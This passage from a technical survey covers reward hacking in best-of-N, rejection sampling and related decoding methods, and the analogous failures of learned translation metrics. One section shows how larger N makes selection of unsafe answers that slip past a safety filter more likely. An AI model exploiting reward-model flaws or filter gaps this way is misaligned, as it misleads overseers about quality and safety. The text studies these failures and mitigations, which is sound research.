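2. It finds the threshold c at which the factors max{0, w · (r − c)} average one.
3. It goes through a list of draws and accepts each with probability equal to its factor divided by the largest factor possible.
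4. It returns the first accepted answer. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the prior.

With the three answers A, B and C at w = 4, the threshold is 0.625 and the new method gives them probabilities of 0, 0.45 and 0.55. The tilted distribution gives C a probability of 0.95 at the same w. If C is the fabrication, the average true reward is 0.45 for the new method and 0.05 for the tilted distribution. Drawing more answers only makes the method approximate its probabilities more closely, so quality has a guaranteed minimum that does not depend on N. Increasing w is still dangerous, because the method always returns C at w = 10 and above.

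The gentler slope also reduces computation. With rewards from 0 to 1, rejection sampling from the tilted distribution can need about exp(w) draws, which is almost 500 million at w = 20. The new method needs about w draws, up to a logarithmic factor. With the ideal w, the new method's shortfall is about √(C · ε²), and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a substantially smaller one. But the ideal w depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

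They tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and up to 8,192 draws per question. These are the changes in accuracy relative to the prior on GSM8K:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

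Best-of-N ended up below the prior only with the smallest reward model, which is also where the new method helped most. Across three benchmarks and four reward models, rejection sampling scored higher than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours rejection sampling, because its scores use the best w for each task, while best-of-N had to use its largest N.

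Huang and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks understate the benefit. Under their theory, best-of-N with a well-chosen N should be close to optimal when an answer is simply right or wrong. The benefit could be larger in tasks where quality varies by degree, such as judging a whole proof.

### Penalising unusual answers

A χ² penalty restricts all departures from the prior alike, even where the reward model is reliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this as too conservative and instead lowers the reward of particular answers.

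The method trains a second network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal features. The predictions are less accurate for answers unlike those in training, so the prediction error measures how unusual an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and returns the answer with the highest adjusted reward.

The main tests used a Llama model with three billion parameters, the OASST reward model and up to 512 answers per question. The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two benchmarks test whether its penalty works on unfamiliar tasks. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them outside mathematics. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

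| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. The paper's text describes the improvement as monotonic, but accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak.

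On the two harder benchmarks, the program did better when it ignored the reward and chose the most ordinary answer. The penalty can limit the damage from an inaccurate reward, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by reward alone scored 1.7%, and adding the penalty recovered only about half of what the penalty achieved by itself.

Being ordinary is also an imperfect sign of quality. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that didn't follow the requested format near the top, and subtracting the penalty moved it close to the bottom. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct solution in the requested format from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from a preference for the usual format. The penalty could also lower the rank of an unusually good solution because it is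 unusual, and these accuracy scores don't measure that risk separately.

The strength of the penalty mattered less than its design. With both scores on the same scale, penalty weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave final GSM8K accuracies of 80.2% and 81.0%. When the second network instead predicted the features of a random network, the best final accuracy was 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones but usually gave lower final accuracy, probably because they also predicted unusual answers well.

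The supporting theorem assumes that the true reward is a linear function of an answer's features and that the learned reward is wrong only along unfamiliar directions. Real reward models are much more complicated. The main comparison also covers only one language model and one reward model.

### Searching behind a safety filter

Some systems use a safety filter to remove dangerous answers and a reward model to pick the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the filter misses a few unsafe answers. The reward model may score those answers highly, and sampling more answers (a larger N) gives it more chances to select one.

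Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe answer. Best-of-N selects an unsafe answer 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that this probability approaches one as N grows if, at very high rewards, unsafe answers outnumber safe ones by a large enough margin. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors.

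In their main experiment, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a separate classifier decided whether the selected answer was actually unsafe. The results depended on the reward model:

| Reward model | Unsafe selections, N = 1 | Unsafe selections, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|
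| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |

The percentages exclude cases in which the filter rejected every answer. Both rows use the same answers and the same filter, so the difference must come from the ranking. At N = 256, the filter left only unsafe answers in 1.6% of cases under either reward model. In another 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork, safe answers remained but an unsafe one had the highest reward.

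Wachi and colleagues also adapted Huang and colleagues' rejection sampling to the answers that pass the filter. This kept the rate of unsafe selections closer to that of a random choice, which helped with the Beaver reward model. With Skywork, however, it selected unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Limiting the search also limits the benefit of a good reward model, so it is not always safer. The method also cannot identify which answers the filter wrongly admitted, so it can limit how often they are selected but cannot remove them.

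### Searching over reasoning steps

Process reward models score partial solutions, so they can guide a search step by step, as in Geuter and colleagues' method. Wachi and colleagues exclude such searches from their theory because later candidates depend on earlier scores. They suspect, but did not test, that steering a search repeatedly amplifies errors more than choosing among independent answers does.

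More search can make errors more likely by providing more chances to select a flawed step that the process reward model overrates. Suppose the language model writes a certain kind of flawed step 1% of the time, and the reward model always scores it above the alternatives. A ten-step solution written without search contains such a step 9.6% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight versions of each step raises this to 55%, and choosing among 32 raises it to 96%. In best-of-N over complete solutions, a single overrated step may do less harm because the rest of the solution also affects the score.

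More search improves the result when the search runs step by step and the process reward model gives low scores to flawed steps. The search then drops a mistake before later steps can build on it, and widening the search gives more chances to find a correct step. Whether widening helps therefore depends on how often the reward model scores a flawed step above an available correct one.

The rule for combining step scores can also reintroduce the length problems seen in translation. Suppose each score is the estimated probability that a step is correct, and the program multiplies them. A sound solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60, while a three-step solution with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 scores 0.63, so the search selects the short solution with a doubtful step. Averaging the scores favors padded solutions instead. A two-step solution with scores of 0.95 and 0.50 averages 0.73,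 and adding eight trivial restatements at 0.99 each raises the average to 0.94. These effects follow from the arithmetic alone, but a narrow search could fail to reach the solutions that show them, just as a narrow beam failed to reach the empty translations.

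## What did translation learn from decoding towards a learned quality metric?

Translation metrics such as COMET and BLEURT are trained to estimate quality, unlike the language model in shallow fusion. Each is a pretrained language model further trained on people's ratings of machine translations. A reward model is trained in nearly the same way, but on people's choices between two answers. When translation researchers began to select outputs with these metrics, they were optimising a learned estimate of quality, and they could have professional translators check the results.

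### Overlong translations from tuning to BLEU

Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), a method for tuning the weights of a statistical translation system to BLEU, learns from pairs of candidate translations. For each sentence, it:

1. samples 5,000 pairs from all the candidates found so far;
2. drops pairs that differ by five points or less on BLEU+1, a version of BLEU for single sentences;
3. keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences;
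4. adjusts the weights so that the better translation in each pair gets the higher total.

The system then translates everything again with the new weights, and the results join the pool of candidates.

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, used PRO to tune an Arabic–English system on the longer half of its tuning sentences. In the first round, the better translations averaged 45.2 words and the worse ones 44.6, and PRO began to favour longer output. By the third round, the worse translations averaged 261 words, while the human references averaged 53. These "monsters" were strings of unrelated words and phrases with a BLEU+1 of about 2 out of 100. PRO trains on the 50 pairs with the largest score differences, which were likely to include monsters because they scored so low. As a result, it mostly learned to tell ordinary translations from monsters. The tuned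 system scored 44.6 BLEU on the test set, compared with 47.5 for minimum error rate training, the older standard method.

The metric scored the monsters correctly, so this was not reward hacking. Another tuning method reached 47.6 with the same BLEU+1 objective. Limiting the length difference within a pair to five words raised PRO's result to 48.1, and keeping 50 random pairs gave 47.9. Reward models also learn from pairs, so they might learn little about the difference between a good answer and a better one from a training set full of absurd rejected answers.

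An earlier paper, *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012), describes a fault closer to reward hacking. BLEU+1 raises the part of BLEU that counts matching word sequences but leaves the penalty for short output unchanged. The resulting imbalance was one reason systems tuned with PRO produced translations that were too short.

### Choosing the translation most like the others

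BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference, which does not exist when a system translates a new sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, the method that Eikema and Aziz recommended, uses the system's own samples instead:

1. Draw N translations from the system.
2. Score each one with the metric, treating every other sample in turn as the reference.
3. Average the scores of each translation.
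4. Return the translation with the highest average.

Suppose a system draws four translations of a sentence about a train that leaves at 9:15. Sample D is unrelated to the source, and sample C is worded correctly but gives the wrong time. The table gives the metric's score for each pair.

| Sample | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train leaves at 9:15." | – | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
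| B: "The train is departing at 9:15." | 0.80 | – | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C: "The train departs at 9:50." | 0.88 | 0.90 | – | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| D: "The hotel was very clean." | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |

The program returns C because its wording lies between A and B and a difference in time barely lowers this metric's score. If the metric deducted 0.3 whenever two times differed, the averages for A, B and C would be 0.49, 0.50 and 0.43, and the program would return B. It rejects D in both cases because D resembles none of the others.

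The score has no separate term for the prior. More probable translations appear more often among the samples, so the prior already influences both the candidates and the stand-in references. Adding the log-probability would count the prior twice.

Other metrics judge a translation against the source alone, without a reference. Reranking samples with such a metric is the same as best-of-N. It takes N metric calls instead of about N², but it doesn't compare the samples with each other. If the metric overrates D, the program may choose it no matter how much it differs from the other three translations.

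### What professional translators thought

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had professional translators mark errors in the selected translations. A minor error usually cost one point and a major error five. These are the results for English–German news:

| Output | BLEU | Log-probability | Human error score (lower is better) |
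|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with chrF | 34.2 | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with YiSi | 34.2 | −11.4 | 2.45 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | −38.0 | 0.39 |

Decoding towards any of these metrics raised that metric's score against real human references. But the translators found more errors than in beam search output when the metric was chrF, which compares sequences of characters, or YiSi, which compares word meanings. They found fewer errors with BLEURT, although the improvement for German–English was smaller, from 0.35 to 0.27, and not statistically significant. With BLEURT, BLEU fell by up to nine points and the translations were much less probable under the prior, so moving far from the prior's most probable wording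 can improve a translation.

The method made translations worse, as rated by translators, when it used a smaller translation model. BLEURT rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the translators' average rating on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 for beam search to 3.55. With the larger model, the rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. A weak model hurts in two ways because it supplies both the candidates and the stand-in references. Taking only the references from the smaller model lowered BLEURT from 79.0 to 76.2, and taking only the candidates from it lowered BLEURT to 73.0. Best-of-N with a reward model has only the problem of weak candidates, since it doesn't use stand-in references.

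Freitag and colleagues also reranked the 1,000 samples with two versions of COMET-QE, a metric that needs no reference:

| Output | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT 0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Reranked by COMET-QE 2020 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranked by COMET-QE 2021 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

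Both rerankers chose translations that people rated below beam search output, and some of these had nothing to do with the source. Each version of the metric scored the other's choices above beam search, so an engineer who selected with one and checked with the other would have measured an improvement. The experiment does not show that reranking lowered quality relative to the prior, because a random sample could have been worse. It also used only one value of N, so it cannot show at which N quality peaked.

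### Wrong numbers and universal translations

Optimising strongly for a metric can reveal errors that it doesn't penalise enough. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used several metrics to choose between sampled translations of German and English news, then counted mistranslated numbers. The error rate was 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, but 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. In one example, decoding with COMET selected a translation that said a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970, although most of the samples had the right year.

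They then made small changes to correct translations and measured how much the 2020 version's score fell. Replacing one digit in a number lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 points, while replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.18 to 0.27. Changes to names also had little effect. The difference remained when they used human translations as references, so the poor quality of the samples was not the only cause.

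The fault was hard to remove. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that had wrong numbers or names and lowered scores. On German–English, a measure of how well the numbers matched the source rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, still below the 95.9% for beam search. They suspect that the pretrained network underneath COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which later training may not easily undo.

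Training a translation system on a metric can expose stranger errors. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German system to maximise BLEURT. BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. For 689 of about 3,000 test sentences, the system produced the same garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff. This text scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.90 against "a", so it would score well as a translation of almost anything. The parallel training data contained many hotel reviews, which may explain why the system produced this text and why it scored well. Training on another metric, BARTScore, led to output that repeated "Mallorca!".

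Decoding is less likely to find such a text. Best-of-N can raise its probability at most N-fold, and minimum Bayes risk decoding with a sound metric would reject it because it differs from the other samples. Token-by-token guidance with a large w has no such limit, so a similar fault in a reward model would be more dangerous there. These are inferences from how the methods work. The problem persists in newer metrics, at least in training. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents errors in Google's MetricX metric that translation models exploited during reinforcement learning.

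### When the evaluation shares the bias

The obvious precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether this works. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected with many different metrics and had people rate the results on six language pairs. These are average scores over all the languages in the automatic tests:

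| Output | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Selected by MetricX-QE | 84.4 | 78.3 | 49.3 |

The first two columns show neural metrics that were not used for selection, and scores on both improved. Human raters judged the selected translations worse than greedy output. In general, selecting with a single neural metric improved scores on other neural metrics, but human raters did not rate the translations better than greedy output.

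For example, in a story about an online order, the source means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MetricX and XCOMET-XXL favoured a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 scored that translation below the greedy one.

These results seem to contradict the earlier success with BLEURT. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that this is because the translation model had changed. Gemini's greedy output was already fluent, so selection could improve fluency only slightly, while the metric's errors still reduced accuracy. If so, a method that helped an older model may harm a newer one even with the same metric. However, only one rater judged each source segment in their human evaluation, so individual differences are less certain than the overall pattern.

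In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem metric interference, where the same metric, or a related one, influences both the output and its evaluation. When they used COMET to select among 20 English–Chinese translations, COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 but chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. About a third of the translations accounted for this disagreement, and on most of the rest the two metrics agreed about whether quality had changed. The same happened with language models as judges. Selecting Chinese–English translations with Prometheus 2, a model trained to evaluate text, raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8.

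Interference also affected a public competition at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where a system that decoded towards COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human ratings. The next year's organisers warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank, and said that human ratings would replace it (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*).

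Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the affected score. They trained a model to predict COMET from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had helped to select, and then used its predictions in place of COMET for the 2024 system. The table gives the agreement with human rankings, where 1 is perfect, for comparisons that include this system:

| Evaluation | All systems | High-quality systems |
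|---|---|---|
| COMET, the metric used in decoding | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Predicted COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Switching to another neural metric was no better than keeping the one that had influenced the output. chrF, which belongs to a different family, is harder to exploit by accident, but it was by far the least accurate. The correction helped slightly with high-quality systems and made no difference overall, though versions with other combinations of metrics and training systems reached 0.866. An evaluation metric has to be both accurate and independent of the metric used for selection, but the most accurate metrics tend to be related.

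### Which precautions work for reward models?

Translation researchers now combine several precautions. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric for selection only, evaluates with five others from different families, and adds human ratings for English–Japanese.

An independent metric is harder to find for open-ended answers. They have no counterpart to chrF, so the evaluator is usually a second reward model or a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using the most capable judge could therefore make the evaluation less independent.

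Changing the provider may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Six such judges were worth only 1.88 independent votes. A textbook formula gives nearly the same figure. If k judges have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

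k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent votes, which is 1.9 for six judges at ρ = 0.42. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, or 2.4 votes, however many similar judges join. Adding five less accurate open-weight judges raised the measured value to 3.83, because their errors overlapped less with those of the leading models.

Human ratings avoid the errors that models share, and in translation they overturned several conclusions that neural metrics had supported. They are a weaker safeguard for chat answers if raters share the reward model's biases. A translator can check a sentence against its source, but a rater who likes long, confident answers may miss a false claim, and the reward model may have been trained on ratings from people with the same preference.

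Amrhein and Sennrich's test could be applied directly to reward models. An engineer could change a digit, a name or a "not" in a correct answer and compare the drop in reward with the drop from a harmless rewording. If the harmless rewording lowers the reward more, stronger optimisation is likely to let such errors through. Best-of-N with a large N can then reveal faults nobody thought to test for, as minimum Bayes risk decoding did for COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich's retraining experiment suggests that faults will be easier to find than to remove.

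### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Combining metrics was the most successful remedy in translation. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 samples under each metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Human raters significantly preferred translations chosen by an ensemble of neural and word-matching metrics to greedy output. In Yan and colleagues' training experiments, adding either COMET or BERTScore to BLEURT stopped the system from repeating its hotel review.

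Averaging ranks also helps with reward models because it removes their arbitrary units. One extremely high reward would dominate an average of scores, but it counts only as a first place in an average of ranks.

Whether an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors overlap. We can write member i's reward for an answer as

r_i = q + s + e_i

where q is true quality, s is an error that all members share and e_i is the member's own error. Averaging k members leaves q and s unchanged. If the members' own errors are independent and equally large, their contribution to the variance falls to 1/k of its original size. Suppose one of five reward models overrates a fabricated answer by 3 points. The average overrates it by only 0.6. If all five overrate it by 3 points, so does the average. Taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty for disagreement would not help, because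 the members agree.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that shared errors can be exploited only if they differ between answers to the same prompt, because an error that is the same for every answer doesn't change which one wins. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. If that average is biased, adding members brings the result closer to the biased policy.

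Experiments with reward models support this. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in both reinforcement learning and reranking. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both kinds did better than single models. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all members shared some errors.

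Reward ensembles may therefore work less well than the success in translation suggests. Kovacs and colleagues' metrics included several neural architectures and formulas that only match words or characters, whereas developers often fine-tune all the members of a reward ensemble from the same base model. A weaker reward model from another family could improve such an ensemble more than another strong one from the same family, as the open-weight judges did on RewardBench.

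### Adding similarity to best-of-N

Minimum Bayes risk decoding can also limit reward hacking directly. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, draw N answers and return the one with the highest

average similarity to the N answers + w · r(x, y)

Similarity is the cosine between two answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. At w = 0 the method is minimum Bayes risk decoding, and as w grows without limit it becomes best-of-N. In the train example, the unrelated sample D has an average similarity of 0.10, compared with 0.63 for C. D can win only if its reward is higher than C's by at least 0.53 points at w = 1, or 5.3 points at w = 0.1.

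The similarity term measures distance from the prior with the Wasserstein distance instead of KL. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into another, with each move weighted by how dissimilar the two texts are. If a program always returns the same answer, all the probability must move to that answer, so the distance is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples. The answer with the highest average similarity to the samples is therefore the closest to the prior by this measure.

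For a program that always returns answer y, the KL divergence is −log π_ref(y | x), which depends heavily on exact wording and length. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are unrelated outcomes under KL, although they mean nearly the same thing. Across 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, the KL value ranged from 627 to 5,870. Jinnai and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to best-of-N usually gave no improvement. This may be partly because the answers are already sampled from the prior, so the penalty counts the prior a second time by adding its log-probability.

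The experiments tested the similarity term with two language models, three proxy reward models and up to 128 answers per prompt. A stronger reward model, Eurus, stood in for true reward. The proxies' scores correlated only loosely with those from Eurus (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). In most settings, the new method had a lower proxy reward than best-of-N but a higher Eurus score, as we would expect if it reduced reward hacking. The experiments included no human ratings, so the result could partly reflect Eurus and the similarity measure favoring the same kinds of answers.

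The best weight varied widely. Converted to w, these are the values that gave the highest Eurus score on development prompts:

| Prompts | SHP-Large | SHP-XL | OASST |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 2 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Helpfulness | 20 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Harmlessness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Different units may explain the differences between reward models, but not the 40-fold range within the SHP-Large column. For OASST, 0.05 was the smallest weight tested, so a smaller one might have done better. Tuning needed only about ten prompts to find a nearly optimal weight, but it relied on a better judge than the proxy.

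The similarity term protects against unusual answers that the reward model overrates, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the drafts make. Suppose six of ten drafts reach the same wrong answer, one is right and the other three are wrong in different ways. If similarity is 0.9 between drafts with the same answer and 0.6 between drafts with different answers, a draft with the common wrong answer has an average similarity to the other nine of 0.77, and the correct draft has 0.60. To win, the correct draft needs a reward 0.17 points higher than the common wrong answer's at w = 1, and 3.3 points higher at w = 0.05.

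## How can the weight be set when true quality is costly to measure?

Once a person has transcribed a recording, a program can score every output a recogniser produces for it against that transcript. A person's rating of a chatbot's answer applies only to that answer, so someone has to judge again whenever a new reward weight changes the text. McDermott and colleagues' shallow fusion grid covered 28 settings and about 7,500 queries, or about 210,000 outputs. A program could score them all against the same transcripts, but human judges would have had to read each distinct output.

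### Searching for the weight

A grid search is practical for λ and γ because ten values for each make only 100 combinations. Statistical translation systems had many more weights, and ten values for each of ten weights would make ten billion combinations.

Minimum error rate training, which Franz Och introduced for translation in 2003, avoids the grid search. It keeps a list of candidate translations for each sentence and varies one weight at a time. Each candidate's total score is a straight line in that weight, so the top candidate changes only where two lines cross. The program calculates these crossings, computes the metric once for each interval between them, and moves the weight into the best interval. After adjusting the other weights the same way, it translates all the sentences again, adds the new candidates to the lists, and repeats.

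The metric changes in steps as the weights change, and it has many local maxima. The search can stop at any of them, depending on where it starts. Programs usually start from several random points, so two runs on the same data can return different weights and different test scores. A small gain in a single run may come from random variation in tuning alone.

The same calculation could save human effort in steering if a program returns the candidate with the highest log π_ref + w · r from a fixed list. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, it returns A below w = 0.69, B from there to 1.10 and C above that, so judging three answers is enough to know the quality at every weight. In a longer list, many candidates never score highest at any weight and don't need to be judged. This doesn't work for guidance during generation, because changing the weight changes the candidates.

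### Training with the weight in place

Even an exhaustive search finds the best weight only for the data it uses. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (Meng, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tuned a fusion weight on phone calls and used it on five other kinds of speech as well. Word error rate on the calls fell from 8.4% to 7.7%, but the average over all six test sets rose from 11.4% to 11.8%.

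Training can instead adapt the model to the fusion. Gulcehre and colleagues' deep fusion trains a gate that controls how much the language model's internal state affects the translation at each token. Cold fusion, described earlier, includes the language model from the start of training.

Meng and colleagues keep the weighted sum of shallow fusion and train the recogniser to work with a weight that they fix in advance:

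1. A beam search with the combined score finds the top few transcripts of a training recording.
2. The program turns their totals into probabilities that sum to one over this list.
3. It multiplies each transcript's word errors by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected number of errors.
4. Training adjusts the recogniser to lower that number, while the language model and its weight stay the same.

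One version uses shallow fusion with λ = 0.25. Another also subtracts the recogniser's internal language model, with a weight of 0.05. The table gives WERs in per cent. The first three result columns come from a recogniser trained with the same error-based method but without a language model.

| Test set | No language model | Fusion, λ tuned on calls | Fusion, λ tuned on each set | Trained with fusion | Trained with fusion and subtraction |
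|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 8.37 | 7.74 | 7.74 | 7.70 | 7.58 |
| Meetings | 16.07 | 18.99 | 15.97 | 17.54 | 15.87 |
| Common Voice (read text) | 11.75 | 12.35 | 11.33 | 11.34 | 10.51 |
| Average of six sets | 11.43 | 11.78 | 11.00 | 11.07 | 10.43 |

Training with a fixed λ did almost as well on average as tuning λ on each test set, although fusion still made the meeting transcripts worse. Training with subtraction did better, averaging 10.43%. Subtraction without this training averaged 10.69%, even with both weights tuned on each test set.

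This approach trains the recogniser to work with a given weight. It removes the need to tune the weight for each kind of speech, but it ties the recogniser to one language model. It also needs transcripts to count errors during training, so it cannot be applied directly to open-ended answers.

### Training a language model for best-of-N

The closest counterpart in steering is training a language model to account for a reward model that will later choose among its answers. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any decoding procedure, some transformation of the reward makes ordinary RLHF produce the best model for that procedure. The best model is the one that maximizes the win rate over the prior after decoding, minus a KL penalty on the trained model.

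Their method first converts each reward to a percentile. For every training prompt, the program draws 100 answers from the prior and replaces the reward of a new answer with the share of those 100 that the new answer beats. It then transforms this percentile u, for example to exp(10u), and runs RLHF with the result. Under this transformation, moving from the 90th percentile to the 100th adds 55 times as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 60th. This suits best-of-N, which keeps only the top answer, so a model gains more from occasional excellent answers than from a better average.

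With N = 4, this training raised win rates by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and up to 8% on Reddit summaries, compared with the best existing method. Balashankar and colleagues also used −exp(−10u), which penalises the worst answers most, to prepare a model for attackers who draw many answers and use the most harmful one. Win rates there rose by up to 5%. All win rates come from a larger reward model, whose judgements matched human preferences about 77% of the time.

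The exponential transformation relies most on the reward model's highest scores, where errors are most likely to affect selection. If the top 5% of answers were overrated, training would make those answers more common. The gains under a separate judge suggest that this was not the main effect in these experiments, but the result could differ with another reward model.

Percentiles are useful even without the training. They give w a common unit, because the prior's answers always have percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, and this bounded range also rules out a heavy tail. With percentile rewards, the tilted distribution at w = 10 has an average percentile of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 1.30 nats, while best-of-9 has the same average and a KL of 1.31 nats. For weights of about 5 or more, weight w is roughly equivalent to best-of-N with N = w − 1.

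Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts to check whether raw rewards already behave like percentiles. On most prompts the rewards did not, and the relationship between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt. A single weight on the raw reward therefore influences the answers to some prompts much more strongly than others.

The conversion discards the size of differences between answers, so a prompt with 100 nearly identical answers gets the same spread of rewards as one whose answers range from excellent to dangerous. It is also imprecise for a method that depends on the top few per cent, because the error bound that Balashankar and colleagues quote locates percentiles from 100 draws only to within 0.14 at 95% confidence.

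### Calculating the hacking threshold

Percentiles also make it possible to calculate the hacking threshold for best-of-N from a single set of judged answers. As in the earlier KL calculation, the winner's percentile u has the density N · u^(N−1), whatever the prompt or the reward model. Let t(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Then

average true reward under best-of-N = integral from 0 to 1 of t(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

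Suppose true reward equals the percentile up to 0.95 and is zero above it. The reward model then orders the lower 95% of answers correctly, but the answers it ranks in the top 5% are worthless. The integral is N/(N + 1) · 0.95^(N+1).

| N | Average percentile | Chance that the winner is worthless | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
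| 8 | 0.89 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

Setting the slope to zero gives N · (N + 1) = −1/log 0.95, or 19.5, so the peak is at N = 3.94. For a faulty share of e, the best N is about 1/√e. It is 9 or 10 for a share of 1%, and 31 for 0.1%. Reducing the faulty share 50-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, therefore raises the best number of draws only about eightfold.

Khalaf and colleagues automate this calculation in a procedure called HedgeTune:

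1. Collect answers that have both a proxy reward and a true reward.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile.
3. For a trial N, estimate the slope of the average true reward by adding up the true rewards, each multiplied by (1/N + log u) · N · u^(N−1).
4. Find the N at which the slope is zero and round it to a whole number.

Similar formulas apply to soft best-of-N, where the procedure tunes w at a fixed N, and to best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional answers, then returns the highest-scoring one. With percentile rewards, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for its average reward. This makes it a practical substitute for the tilted distribution, and it has only one setting to tune.

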